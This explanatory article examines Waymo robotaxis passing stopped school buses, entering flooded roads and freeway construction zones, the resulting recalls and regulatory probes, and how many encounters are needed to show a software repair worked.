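Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Atlanta's school district reported that six Waymos drove past such buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about one of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children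 getting off, and turned left around it.

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district demanded that the company stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

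Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and sent a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to visit a workshop because they already had the corrected software.

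This cause can't explain every violation. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and links 12 citations to the fault, but Atlanta's cases began in May. Austin's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but Waymo did not deploy the release widely until mid-September. The earlier violations probably had other causes, and a repair aimed at this one could have left them in place.

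Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. Five more violations followed, and the district argued that they showed the updates weren't working. They are weak evidence, since some of the cars may still have had the old software. The district also told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December. That would be stronger evidence if the violation took place after 17 November, but the spokesman didn't say when it happened.

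School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that in early December the district's transport official offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and that Waymo brought two cars. Waymo says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions. Such data should help the software recognise a bus and its signals, but a parking lot is less useful for teaching a car how to behave in moving traffic.

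A different failure occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote helper a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The helper, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt. The car had stopped and requested help, so correcting its software's priorities could not have prevented this violation. The school district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

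### How both companies' and regulators' statements can be true

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles. The recall covered 172 more, and nobody has explained the difference. NHTSA's reason for the query, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

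The two statements cover different periods and count different things. The table shows one way both could be true. The failures are invented, and the mileages are rough estimates based on 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025 and 4 million in mid-2026.

| Period | Miles driven | Failures | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to mid-November 2025 | 16 million | 12 | 0.75 |
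| Mid-November 2025 to March 2026 | 48 million | 20 | 0.42 |
| April to early November 2026 | 128 million | 0 | 0 |

In this example, 20 of the 32 failures happened after the November repair, but the failure rate fell by 44 percent immediately and reached zero in April. NHTSA would be right to ask why the repair had not stopped the failures, although Waymo could correctly say that its cars had improved. Later changes might have brought the rate to zero, in which case the April figure would not show that the November repair had worked.

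Failures may also have continued after March without any citations. Waymo's monitoring found the event of 22 September 2025, which did not lead to a citation. Austin's evidence came from cameras on its buses, and a district without such cameras depends on a police officer or another witness. Schools also close for the summer, so several weeks without a citation in that period don't show whether the repair worked.

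Citations also leave out the times a vehicle stopped correctly. Waymo's safety chief claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school police had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 20 citations are about 0.3 percent of that total. Whether Waymos broke the law more often than other vehicles depends on their share of the vehicles that met stopped buses, which is unknown. If that share was 0.1 percent, they broke the law about three times as often, but if it was 1 percent, they did so less often. Even if the share were known, the comparison couldn't confirm the safety chief's claim, because most of these citations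 predate the repair.

### How many encounters are enough

In a December 2025 information request, NHTSA asked how often each Waymo had encountered a stopped school bus. The news reports on the recall query don't give an answer.

Suppose the cars failed in one of every 500 encounters before a repair, and the developer wants to show that they now fail in fewer than one in 5,000. By the rule of three, this takes 15,000 encounters (3 × 5,000) without a failure. At the old rate, that many encounters would have produced about 30 failures.

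| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Failures observed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 5,000 | 1 | about 23,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 5,000 | 2 | about 31,500 |

The developer could therefore learn fairly quickly that the repair had helped, but would need ten times as many encounters to show a tenfold improvement. If 1,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would reach 15,000 encounters in three school weeks. If a city had only 100 of these cars, they would need 150 school days, most of a school year.

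These numbers assume that the developer notices every failure. If it notices half of them, 15,000 encounters without a known failure show only that the true rate is below one in 2,500. Searching the fleet's logs for school buses is better than waiting for citations, but the search would miss any bus that a car had mistaken for a lorry. An independent check could compare the cars' positions with the school district's records of when and where buses stopped. Reviewers could then watch the footage whenever a car had been close to a stopped bus.

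The encounters also have to be varied. A car that stops 15,000 times behind a bus on a straight road may still fail to stop when it comes out of a side street, as in Atlanta. Waymo's fault appeared with an update to another part of the system, so the developer needs to at least repeat the school-bus tests after each software release before counting earlier encounters as evidence.

The total should include mistakes by remote helpers, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whoever made the mistake. The developer should also list these mistakes separately, since retraining the car won't stop helpers from making them.

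### Why retraining may fail

An end-to-end planner's neural network has no separate school-bus part that engineers can take out and repair. They usually add examples and train the network again to reduce its average error,

L = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the error on example i and N is the number of examples. If 1,000 of 10 million examples show stopped school buses, those examples make up 0.01 percent of the average, and the network can get them wrong with almost no effect on L. Engineers can count each one 100 times, which raises the share to about 1 percent. But the network uses many of the same internal weights to respond to city buses, fire engines and parked lorries, so the extra training may change how the car behaves around those as well. It might start waiting behind every large yellow vehicle.

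Koopman's explanation for repairs that don't hold is roughly that retraining an end-to-end system may leave the fault in place or disturb something else. This is conjecture when applied to Waymo's school-bus problem, because outsiders don't know how much of the cars' behaviour around buses depends on a single network. Waymo's recall filing describes a prediction method and a feature for priority vehicles as distinct, which suggests that at least some parts of the system were separate.

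The filing confirms that a change in one part can cause a failure in another. The priority-vehicle feature already existed, and the trouble began when the predictions it relied on changed. This can also happen in a system with separate parts, although the cause is probably easier to find there.

A fixed rule, such as never passing a school bus with flashing lights, avoids some of the uncertainty of retraining. But the car still has to recognise the lights, and the car in Austin sent its helper a query about that. Waymo's correction prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way, so testers should check what happens when an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo stopped for a school bus.

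### Changing the driving or withdrawing the car

Waymo's roadworks recall began with six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

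Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. The company also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote helpers more ways to assist. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

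One month later, a sudden downpour trapped another empty Waymo in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. A journalist riding in a different Waymo during the storm got stuck three times. The second time, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, she said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

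| Problem | Vehicles recalled | Remedy | Effect on the cars | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 | Changed the driving | NHTSA reported further incidents |
| Floods | 3,791 | Weather and map limits, April 2026 | Withdrew the cars | Cars got stuck in Atlanta in May |
| Roadworks | 3,871 | Freeway pause from 19 May 2026 | Withdrew the cars | Driving resumed from 25 June |
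| Roadworks | Same 3,871 | New software and procedures, June 2026 | Mainly changed the driving | Three cars entered a closure in November |

Withdrawing the cars works immediately if the operator can tell where the danger will be. A pause on freeways is easy to enforce because the map shows every freeway. A flood restriction depends on a forecast, and the Atlanta storm arrived before the alert. Even a perfect withdrawal doesn't show how well a car drives in the conditions it now avoids. A fleet that never encounters a flood has no flood failures or successes to count, so the rule of three can't set an upper limit on its failure rate in floods.

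A change to the driving can provide that proof, but only after enough encounters. The seven Waymos in the Bay Area failed on the same day and in the same way, so their failures are closer to one than to seven. The same applies to the dead signals in the San Francisco power cut. Likewise, 100 cars that avoid one closure provide much less evidence than 100 cars that avoid 100 different closures.

The flood recall also shows how a narrow definition can limit a repair. It covered only "higher-speed" roads, but the journalist's car first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 and that Waymo paused its service there. A repair for fast roads might have worked perfectly without helping on slower city streets.

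### California's freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass the officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from freeways, and the order became public on 17 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

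The California DMV's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving is well established, since several news outlets quote the department and Waymo confirmed it. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV calls the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. The department also said the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets but continued service on ordinary streets.

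The incidents show that the June software did not prevent every entry into a construction zone. They are not enough to tell whether it reduced the rate of entries, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly between June and November.

The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company can't collect that evidence from driverless trips on California freeways, but it told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before a car enters a closure, the failure is prevented and may go uncounted. Waymo would need to simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, as it did when it checked its scenario set against real driving, and report the simulated failures along with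 the real ones.
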